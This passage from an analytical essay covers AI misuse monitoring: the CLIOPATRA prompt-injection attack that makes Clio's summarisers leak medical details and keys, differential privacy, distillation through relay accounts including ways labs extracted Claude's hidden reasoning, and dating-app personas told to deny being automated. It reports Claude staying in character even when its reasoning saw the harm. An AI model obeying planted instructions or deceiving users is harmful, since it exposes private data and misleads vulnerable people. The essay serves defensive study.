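### An attack on the filters

In March 2026 Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz published *CLIOPATRA*, an attack on Clio's filters. Their hypothetical attacker wants to find out which disease a particular person discussed with a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and the minimum cluster size. The attacker can open a few accounts and read the published cluster descriptions, but cannot see anyone else's chats.

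The attacker plants chats that resemble what the target probably wrote, so the software tends to group them with the target's chat. The planted chats also bring the cluster up to the minimum size. They contain hidden instructions (a technique called prompt injection) that push the summarising models to include the medical details they are supposed to leave out.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. Claude wrote a realistic medical chat for each of 100 invented patients, and the researchers mixed these with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. They then ran the copy with four families of language models.

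In the study's headline result, the attacker extracted the most medical histories from a copy of Clio running on Qwen, a family of open-weight models. The attacker answered only when a description revealed the disease, which happened for 65 of the 100 patients, and 98.4% of those answers were correct. For comparison, Claude named the right disease for 22% of patients when it had to guess from age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, as the real Clio does, the attacker could answer for only 17 patients, but all 17 answers were correct.

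The attack also gets weaker as the pool of chats grows, because the planted chats are less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of exposed patients fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. So the 65% figure greatly overstates the risk to an average Claude user. But the 2% are still badly exposed, because the attacker can tell which answers to trust.

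Clio's final layer, a model that checks the descriptions for private information, flagged none of the 163 descriptions that gave away a disease across the four model families. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and gender are common details. In another test, the attacker recovered secret software keys from 56 of 100 coding chats. That test was easier for the attacker because each chat included a request for the key to appear exactly as written.

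### Anthropic's audit and the argument over planted chats

The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic. They say the company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot that shared Clio's results with outside researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The groups studied conversations from April and May but received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic's staff reviewed every description first, and altered or removed fewer than 5% in each study. The company then published the results.

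The privacy rules made mistakes harder to catch, because nobody could read the conversations behind a cluster to check its description. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because staff strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. An analyst looking for misuse would have the same problem, and a false description could lead to innocent people being investigated.

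Anthropic also arranged a privacy audit. Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more available, to try to identify anyone from the published clusters. They identified no one and could only link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

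The auditors worked only from the published results and did not plant chats. Anthropic had judged an attack using planted chats possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The company publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant chats without knowing the sampling dates or the study's question. Enough of those chats would then have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight cluster and get past human reviewers.

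The current version of *CLIOPATRA* replies that the audit does not rule out its attack. Outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, which gives anyone malicious among them the means and a motive to plant chats. The paper argues that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert perhaps millions of conversations, and it cites one of Anthropic's threat reports as evidence that malicious actors do this routinely.

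Anthropic probably has the better argument about the pilot. The attack works only if the target's chat is in the sample, and planting more chats doesn't make that more likely. If a study samples 1% of traffic, someone with one relevant chat has a 99% chance of being left out. But the researchers are right that the filters are weak. Much of the pilot's protection came from sampling and secret dates, and it would mostly disappear if a provider analysed all its traffic every week and shared the results widely. A search for new misuse needs nearly that much coverage and frequency, so its results are safer kept inside the company.

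### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows or plants. It applies to the procedure M that turns data into published results, and it requires that procedure to be partly random. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results. M is differentially private if

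Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability of getting a result in S from one dataset, and the right side limits it using the same probability for the other dataset. ε (epsilon) sets how much one record can change the probability of a result. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record makes any result at most 1.105 times as likely, so a reader of the results learns almost nothing about whether the record was there. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often one in a million or less. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

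Suppose 40 conversations mention a rare disease. If a provider publishes the exact count, an attacker who wrote 39 of them knows that one other person mentioned it. The provider can get pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1 by adding random noise to the count, typically about 10 in either direction, so it might publish 33 or 52. The attacker can't tell from that number whether the fortieth conversation exists. Noise of this size distorts a count of 40 but makes no practical difference to a count of 40,000, so differential privacy works well for common behaviour and badly for rare behaviour.

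### How Urania summarises chats from keywords

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed in *URANIA* how to build a tool like Clio with this guarantee. Their tool, developed at Google, starts as Clio does by turning a summary of each conversation into a point. It then finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, so that one conversation can barely affect where they fall. It keeps secret which conversations belong to which centre.

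Next, the software adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and drops the clusters whose noisy count is too small. For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and assigns each conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts how often the model assigned each keyword, adds noise to the counts and keeps the few keywords with the highest noisy counts.

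Finally, a language model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone. Because this model is never given a conversation or a summary, it cannot repeat a patient's details or follow an instruction hidden in a chat. At this stage, a planted chat can add at most five votes for words already on the list. To keep the list safe too, Liu and colleagues built it from a public collection of chats or from words that many conversations shared.

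The Urania paper measures how much usefulness is lost to the privacy protection by comparing Urania with a simplified, noise-free version of Clio on a public collection of chats. The ε values of the separate steps add up to about 17 at the loosest setting and about 5 at the strictest. Urania covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found at the loosest setting but only 8% at the strictest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300. Even the strictest setting is weak by the formal definition, since ε = 5 lets one conversation make a result up to 148 times as likely.

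In 62% to 70% of comparisons, a language model preferred Urania's summaries to those of the simplified Clio, but when it scored the summaries separately, both tools averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that the keyword list may not have included "Russian". Urania would often mislabel new kinds of misuse too, because the words that distinguish them are unlikely to be on a list of 200 common keywords.

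The privacy test in the same paper was fairly weak. Liu and colleagues ran both tools on small sets of invented conversations. Half the sets included one sensitive medical chat, and the researchers tried to tell from the summaries whether it was there. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since even the simplified Clio, which was unprotected, revealed so little, the test can't show much about Urania's protection.

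The Cliopatra attack is a harder test. Against Urania at ε = 25, the attacker's precision fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models, because noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the summary. At ε = 50, precision was between 58% and 100%. Both values of ε are far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee, but at ε = 25 the noise still protected against the attack much better than Clio's checking model, which caught nothing.

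Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, not everything a user has written. If someone discusses an illness in 20 conversations, their combined ε is 20 times as large. At ε = 0.1 per conversation, that raises the factor from 1.1 to 7.4. Liu and colleagues left protecting a user's whole history to future work. Cohen and colleagues did the same for Calliope, the later Google method that works without coordinates.

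### Image requests and a table of invented users

Google's staff have since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Gemini to create or edit images. It reported on about 800 clusters, such as "Generating images of people in Brazil jerseys" and "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing". The total ε was at most 0.04 with δ = 0, so one conversation could make any published result at most about 4% more likely. This guarantee is far stricter than any in the 2025 tests. The study shows that a provider can get useful results under a strong guarantee if it has a lot of data and asks about popular uses.

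In the same study, Tucker-Ray and colleagues had no information about users, so they didn't know whether anyone came back for a second conversation. They also couldn't read prompts to check the labels. An investigator with only Urania's results couldn't tell whether a cluster of requests for friendly portrait photos came from 5,000 job seekers or from 50 people running fake profiles.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with the questions an analyst wants to answer. A model identifies which attributes the questions depend on, such as the user's task and the kind of answer they asked for. The software builds a set of categories for each attribute and sorts every conversation into them. It then publishes a table of invented conversations whose statistics roughly match the real ones, adding noise to make the process differentially private. An analyst can use this table to estimate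 how often two attributes occur together, which is hard to learn from cluster titles.

At ε = 1, SHIP correctly answered 63% of the questions about WildChat that had definite answers, compared with 6% for Urania and 45% for the best older method. The comparison favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed it to answer questions, whereas Urania is meant for open-ended exploration, which a search for novel misuse needs. When the noise hides a rare category, SHIP asks a language model to suggest what might be missing, so it can recover only the categories that the model generates. Chen and colleagues leave the discovery of unanticipated patterns to future work. SHIP also did badly at recovering long sequences of topics within a conversation, which could matter for misuse that is visible only in the order of the steps.

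### How large a ring has to be

Differential privacy hides a swindler's account exactly as well as a patient's. To see what this means for a ring of k accounts, suppose a provider uses pure differential privacy and treats each account, with everything in it, as one record. Let D₀ be the data with the ring and Dₖ the data after removing its k accounts one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, so the factors multiply:

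Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, a ring of 10 accounts can make any result at most e^1 (about 2.7) times as likely, and a ring of 50 can make it at most e^5 (about 148) times as likely. Let S be the set of results that would lead an analyst to open an investigation, and suppose that a result in S occurs by chance in 0.1% of weeks without a ring. The formula then limits how often the analyst can notice a real ring.

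| Accounts in the ring | Largest possible factor at ε = 0.1 | Highest possible chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 60 | 403 | 40% |
| 100 | 22,026 | no limit |

Better software cannot beat these limits, because they follow from the definition. They also limit precision. If one week in 100 contains a ring of 10 accounts, at most about 2.7% of the investigations that a private system prompts will find a ring. For rings of 50, the limit is about 60%.

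These are upper limits, and a real system may do much worse. Urania and Calliope can both use a noisy threshold to decide which words are common enough to use. Suppose each account contributes one word, with ε = 0.1 and δ at one in a million. By the formula in Liu and colleagues, a word passes only if its noisy count is above 109. A slang term for a new scam would pass about once in 66,000 runs if 10 accounts shared it, and about once in 770 runs if 50 did. About 110 accounts would have to share the term for it to have an even chance of passing.

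The provider could raise ε to detect smaller rings. At ε = 0.5, a ring of 10 reaches the same factor of 148, while the factor for one account rises only from 1.1 to about 1.6, which seems acceptable for a single report. But monitoring is continuous, and the ε values of successive reports on the same accounts add up. A year of weekly reports at ε = 0.5 adds up to 26, which protects nobody. Even at ε = 0.1, the total is 5.2, or a factor of about 180 for an account that is active all year. Cohen and colleagues call it a significant open problem to update such a system without using up its privacy allowance while still distinguishing new trends from noise.

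A guarantee for single conversations, like Urania's, hides rings less well. The 60 spammers in the earlier example had three conversations each, or 180 in total. At ε = 0.1 per conversation, the factor is e^18, about 66 million, so the guarantee no longer prevents an analyst from noticing them. It also doesn't protect an honest person with 180 conversations on one subject. The guarantee applies equally to a ring of 10 accounts and a support group of 10 patients, so any setting that exposes one can expose the other.

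### Private trends first, inspection second

Private analytics can reveal that thousands of people have started using a model in a new way. It will usually miss a ring of a few dozen accounts, and it cannot single out one dangerous user. One compromise is for analysts to watch the trends it produces and, when one looks suspicious, for authorised staff to open the conversations behind it.

This would work reasonably well for large-scale misuse. If a new scam drew in 5,000 accounts within a month, a private trend could show it without anyone reading a chat, and reviewers would never look at most users' conversations. The people in the suspicious cluster would lose the mathematical guarantee once a reviewer opened their chats, and would then depend on access rules and records of who read what for their privacy.

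The number of people whose chats reviewers read depends on how specific the trend is, and noise makes trends vaguer. A million conversations average 270 per cluster when divided into 3,700 clusters, but more than 3,300 when divided into 300, as at Urania's strictest setting. If reviewers have to search a whole cluster to find a misuse ring, stronger privacy in the first stage means they read more innocent people's chats in the second.

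The two-stage design does not resolve the conflict for small rings and lone users, because they rarely or never produce a trend that would prompt an inspection. To catch them, a provider needs tools that examine individual accounts, such as classifiers, payment links or per-account summaries. These tools cannot be strongly differentially private, because a useful detector's output must change sharply when one account goes from harmless to dangerous.

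A provider can run abuse classifiers on the same logs it studies with a system like Urania, because differential privacy limits only what the published results reveal. Google could publish Urania's findings about image requests while its classifiers scan the same prompts. Differential privacy also does not stop staff or the police from reading a particular user's chats.

A company can also design its system so that it cannot read the raw data itself. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system of this kind that Google has deployed for data from people's devices. Each device encrypts its data and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. The processing, including summaries by a language model, runs in sealed areas of server hardware that the operator cannot look into, and only differentially private results come out. Outsiders can verify that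 the system works this way. Staff who noticed a suspicious trend could not read the conversations behind it unless the permitted steps had included a way to inspect them from the start.

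## Copying a model through thousands of fake accounts

Anthropic has described a relay, or unauthorised reseller, that passed its customers' requests through more than 20,000 accounts at once, compared with the 60 controlled by the spammer in the earlier examples. Anthropic says the customers of such relays include rival AI companies that want to copy Claude. They mostly ask for ordinary coding and analysis, so investigators find them mainly through metadata and links between accounts.

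### Distillation, permitted and forbidden

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of tasks to a "teacher" model, saves its answers and trains a less capable "student" model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than developing the same skills independently, and often legitimate. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics routinely distil commercial models for research.

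Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude covertly and on an industrial scale. It does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that distils Claude violates its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. The accounts are usually fraudulent, with false names, stolen cards or stolen API keys.

The most valuable material to copy is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, because a student model can learn the method from it as well as the result. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects.

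Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and it uses these cases to argue for limits on chip exports to China. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from authors and artists over training data.

### A campaign caught before the model came out

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. A consultant might send the same prompt for ordinary work. Anthropic became suspicious when variations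 of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. However, Anthropic does not say when it cut off the accounts or whether it delayed the release, and it describes watching the process "through to model launch", so it is unclear whether the detection left any time to prevent harm. Distillation also does harm gradually, because each saved answer is of some use to the copier, and MiniMax had collected 13 million of them.

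The campaign also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### Alibaba and the limits of rate limits

The September 2026 report covers seven Chinese laboratories. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the transcripts to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

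The simplest defence against this is a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can make. At its peak, the network handled about 3,000,000 exchanges a day across 3,500 accounts. That averages roughly 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Nobody types that much, but a coding agent may send a new request for every step of a task, so a programmer running several agents could plausibly reach it. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would not have affected the average account in the network.

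Other campaigns used each account less. The table includes an earlier count for Alibaba from a letter that Anthropic sent to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on June 10, as ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reported.

| Campaign, as counted by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
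| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

These are averages, and some accounts may have been much busier. But no limit that ordinary users would tolerate could catch an account that makes six requests a day. A limit of 100 requests a day would have slowed Alibaba at its peak, but it would also have slowed many paying programmers, and Alibaba could have kept up the same volume with 30,000 accounts. Rate limits are still worth having because they force an operator to obtain more accounts, which costs money and gives investigators more chances to find a link between them.

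The two counts for Alibaba are hard to reconcile, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. The September figure is about five times the June one, although the periods overlap. At least 122 million exchanges either took place after June 5 or were missed in the first count. If they all came later, traffic averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day over the next eight weeks, when Anthropic already knew about the campaign. If most came earlier, Anthropic missed most of the campaign in its first investigation.

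### How investigators link accounts

Investigators can link any two accounts that share something unusual, such as a payment card, a network address, a pattern of active hours or a peculiar prompt. Groups of accounts with many links between them may be account networks.

A single shared trait is weak evidence because a large provider has so many pairs of accounts to compare. With n accounts, and a probability p that two unrelated accounts share a trait by chance, the expected number of false links is

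n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 × p

Among a million accounts, a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance of linking any given pair would produce about 500,000 false links. If investigators require two such coincidences, and the two are independent, the expected number falls to about 0.5. Often they are not independent, because people who work for the same company may share several traits for one innocent reason. Links are more suspicious when they contradict what the account holders claim, for example when forty customers with different names and countries all start and stop work at the same minute.

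Anthropic reported that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek had shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was distributing one stream of work among them. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the lab. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff, and the timing of the MiniMax traffic matched that company's public product plans. Other AI companies that had seen the same actors on their own services corroborated some of the findings.

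Operators can pay to hide some of these links. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet lines. The prompts are probably harder to hide. Training works best on a lot of data in a consistent format, so a distiller has a reason to send the same instructions repeatedly. Rewording them for each account might make the data worse, and Clio could probably group the reworded prompts anyway.

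A provider may also be able to detect a campaign during its testing phase. Anthropic found that a laboratory had sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A provider that noticed the test in time could have fixed the weaknesses it revealed before the main campaign began, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

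Account links are much less useful when a laboratory buys its data. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. Those conversations came from ordinary people asking for help and would look that way in the usage logs, and nothing about the accounts would point to SenseTime. But SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and that work could leave a trace in the logs.

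### The relay business

Relays serve many people besides the laboratories. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the market in China, where people call relays "transfer stations". Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Anthropic has also found biologists among them. Some customers pay as little as 10% of the official price.

Relays can charge so little because they cut costs or earn extra money in several ways. They can collect free sign-up credits in bulk or divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Some pay with stolen cards, and others secretly substitute a cheaper model. When researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 relays, access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 84% for the official service.

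A relay can also store its customers' conversations and sell them. Chinese developers told Qian that the cheap access was meant to attract customers and that the real profit came from the logs. In May 2026 she could not verify that relays were selling logs systematically, but Anthropic's later account of SenseTime suggests that at least one laboratory was buying them. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own relay through a shell company. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the relay's purpose is to collect training data.

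When customers reach a model through a relay, the provider sees the relay's address instead of theirs, and one account may carry requests from dozens of strangers. The February relay, which had more than 20,000 accounts, mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests, which made detection harder. Shared cards and addresses may therefore identify the relay without showing which customer is copying the model.

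### Why Anthropic attributes before it bans

If a provider bans relay accounts one by one, the relay replaces them, often within hours according to Just Security. Anthropic therefore first tries to identify the organisation behind the activity, so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

At Alibaba's peak rate, one extra week of investigation would let through about 21 million exchanges, more than Anthropic counted for all three laboratories in February. Anthropic can reduce that number by blocking individual requests that its classifiers flag with high confidence as part of a distillation campaign, but blocking also alerts the operator.

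Even a coordinated ban may not end a campaign. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The first ban gave no lead time, but it may still have helped the investigation, since the same prompts reappearing on different accounts just after a ban are good evidence that one customer is using both pools. Some of the accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well, so investigators had to work out who was responsible for the requests, in addition to who ran the accounts.

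Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that enforcement can do much more than this. He argues that ordinary customers fund the relays, so the supply of accounts would survive even if every laboratory stopped buying. He considers penalties against particular companies more promising, but thinks the US government is unlikely to risk its relations with China to impose them.

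Anthropic has also tried to make the copied material less useful, which works even against accounts it has not identified. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Laboratories responded by finding ways to make Claude reconstruct the full text. One way was to edit earlier parts of the conversation, which Anthropic has blocked for new API accounts since Fable 5.1. Stronger safeguards on hacking tasks led Zhipu to give up trying to copy those skills from Fable, but its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

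### Identity checks and who pays for them

In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring some users to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. It can ask for verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

Asking flagged users to verify their identity is gentler than banning them all. The detector in the earlier example flagged 9,999 innocent accounts out of a million. If one in twenty of those users had no suitable document or refused to show it, about 500 would lose access instead of all 9,999. But the other 9,500 or so would have to hand over an identity document and an image of their face because of the detector's mistake. People who travel or use a privacy service may be especially likely to be asked, because their connections can resemble a relay's.

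Organised operators can buy their way past the check. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete identity checks in person. She compares this to the black market around Worldcoin, which verifies people by scanning their irises. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold there for under $30. At $30 each, identities for 3,500 accounts would cost $105,000, which is not much for a company the size of Alibaba. The recruits may suffer more, because criminals can reuse the material collected from them, including images of their faces, to open bank accounts in their names.

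The checks also miss some people. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she can still use Claude in mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering a check.

### Replies and other companies' reports

None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.

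The Chinese government gave a fuller answer after the White House accused Moonshot in July of using Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. China's Ministry of Commerce said that there was no evidence for such accusations and that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also pointed out how soon Chinese models come out after American ones, presumably to suggest that there is too little time to copy them. That argument is weaker if MiniMax did redirect its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

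American companies and agencies have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation, according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. Google also published a report on the problem this year. CyberScoop reported that on September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and described requests spread over many accounts, cloud services and resellers. Beijing rejected those claims too.

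Agreement among several companies makes it more likely that large-scale distillation is happening, but it is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's figures for each laboratory. Anthropic has not published the account records behind its attributions, and all the American companies would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

### Strangers in the logs

The investigation also found requests from people who had never chosen to use Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data.

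The Xiaomi traffic alone contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who thought they were using Kimi, revealed internal code and working passwords from several firms. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded included login details for a Russian government database. Another Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu about one person, who had not used any of these products.

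Anthropic could not have asked these people for consent, and it does not know whether Moonshot ever told its customers. The laboratories first exposed the data by sending it to Claude, but Anthropic's investigators then examined it and published descriptions of some of it. Anthropic may also keep the text for up to two years if its systems flagged the conversations.

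## A fake dating-app network and fraud that no single chat reveals

In April 2026, at least 25,000 users of a group of dating apps were talking to Claude without knowing it. A studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 apps and then to pose as many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic, which calls the operation GTG-15001, found more than 4,700 AI personas active in a two-week period. Almost any one of their messages could have come from an honest app, so investigators could see the fraud only when they put many conversations, accounts and files together.

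### How the apps worked

Users, mainly in the United States, swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were Claude personas and the rest were real people. The real people were gig workers the studio had recruited to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls or follow a user back on social media. When they messaged users, they chose from three replies suggested by another company's model. Users had a quota for messages and matches, which they refilled with coins bought in the app. The studio's software also generated fake likes and visitors, and kept track of users who were starting to doubt that their matches were human.

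The personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. That averages about 36 a day per persona, which an enthusiastic human dater might also send, and about 94 in total for each person contacted, or nearly seven a day. Both averages are slightly too high because Anthropic gives only minimum numbers of personas and people. Actual counts also varied a lot, since some users probably left after three messages and others may have talked for hours. Together, the personas sent about two messages a second. That rate would be conspicuous in a single account, but the studio bought much of its access through relays and rotated between accounts.

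Anthropic says the operation used no new technique, though its scale and business model were new. It compares the studio to someone who in 2025 ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. By August of that year, Anthropic (2025) was already reporting that fraudsters used AI at every stage of their work. Anthropic does not report how much money the users spent.

### Why each chat looked like role-play

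A system prompt contains the standing instructions that an app's developer gives a model before the user's first message. Companion apps use it to give the model a name and a personality and to tell it to stay in character. The studio's system prompt resembled a companion app's. It instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

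Whether a chat like this is deceptive depends on what the user believes. A companion-app user knows that the charming architect is software and may be annoyed if it breaks character, but the same words are deceptive if the user thinks the architect is real. According to Anthropic, no exchange revealed either the deception or the payments. The app sold the coins, so no persona had to ask for money.

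A few sampled cases were a partial exception. In these, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character, sometimes to users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A provider can search a model's reasoning as well as its answers, so these passages might have been an early lead. Anthropic does not say whether anyone noticed them before the investigation.

Filters that read one message at a time do very badly on this sort of conversation. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested three of them on 250 invented dialogues, each covering a week of the friendly early stages of a romance scam. A single flagged message counted as a detection, and the dialogues had 30 to 50 turns a day, so each filter had hundreds of chances to catch each scam. None of them correctly caught any of the 250. OpenAI's moderation tool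 flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but every flag was a mistake, such as labelling a friendly tease as harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 could recognise fraud that used urgent and threatening language, and caught 97.6% of a set of tax scams written that way.

The result is somewhat unfair to providers because GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues and two of the three filters were not designed to detect fraud. Providers' own current classifiers would probably do better, but they would face the same difficulty if they judged each message separately.

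### What a detector sees at four levels

| Level | What the detector reads | What it would probably see in GTG-15001 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One reply | A warm or flirtatious line | Almost any chat |
| Conversation | The system prompt and the whole exchange with one person | A long flirtation with a character who avoids video calls | A companion app |
| Account | Everything sent through one account | Many characters who follow the same stages, perhaps mixed with other relay customers' requests | A company that runs a companion app |
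| Network | Linked accounts, including those of the studio's staff | Over 20 apps, thousands of personas, real people in the same feed, and the developers' files | Hard to find one |

The developers' files were probably the strongest evidence against an innocent explanation. They described features meant to mislead app store reviewers at Apple and Google and to hide that the apps were versions of one product. A legitimate companion app would need neither kind of feature. Anthropic presumably had the files because the studio used Claude for programming, so the evidence of fraud and the fraudulent chats were in different parts of the logs.

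Even at the network level, each provider could see only part of the operation. The model that suggested the gig workers' replies also scored faces for attractiveness and moderated photos, and a third model made the profile pictures. The companies behind those models would have seen what looked like routine work for a dating service. Anthropic shared its findings with them and sent details of the apps to Apple and Google.

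A provider could look for this kind of fraud by comparing its larger customers' system prompts with their public claims, which are not in the logs. System prompts that forbid the model to admit it is software are common, and so are advertisements for dating apps with real people, but only the combination is fraudulent. The check works only if the provider knows which product an account serves, and a relay hides this.

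### Summarising an account

Sumers and colleagues developed hierarchical summarisation for Anthropic, and it works at the account level. A model reads hundreds of short summaries together. The resulting report groups the account's activity by type and assigns it to a tier of harm, which determines whether a person looks at it.

The reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the interactions the model cited and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model may have cited the worst interactions from an otherwise harmless account.

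Anthropic's staff found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. These figures measure whether the summaries are faithful. The team also measured how often the harm ratings for whole accounts agreed with those of human reviewers and used the results to improve its prompts, but it did not publish the detection rate or the precision.

How well this would work on the dating apps depends on how the system groups the summaries. Each persona sent about 500 messages in two weeks, roughly as many as one report might cover. If each report covered one persona, it would describe a devoted companion bot, and all 4,700 reports could pass review. A report on 500 messages drawn from across the studio's traffic would instead describe hundreds of romantic personas with the same habits, all denying that they were software. That wouldn't prove fraud, but it would be a good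 reason to ask the customer what the product is.

It also intrudes on the privacy of the people being deceived, because a reviewer has to read their intimate conversations to find out whether the personas were harmful. These users thought they were confiding in another person and had never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

### Monitors that add up evidence within a conversation

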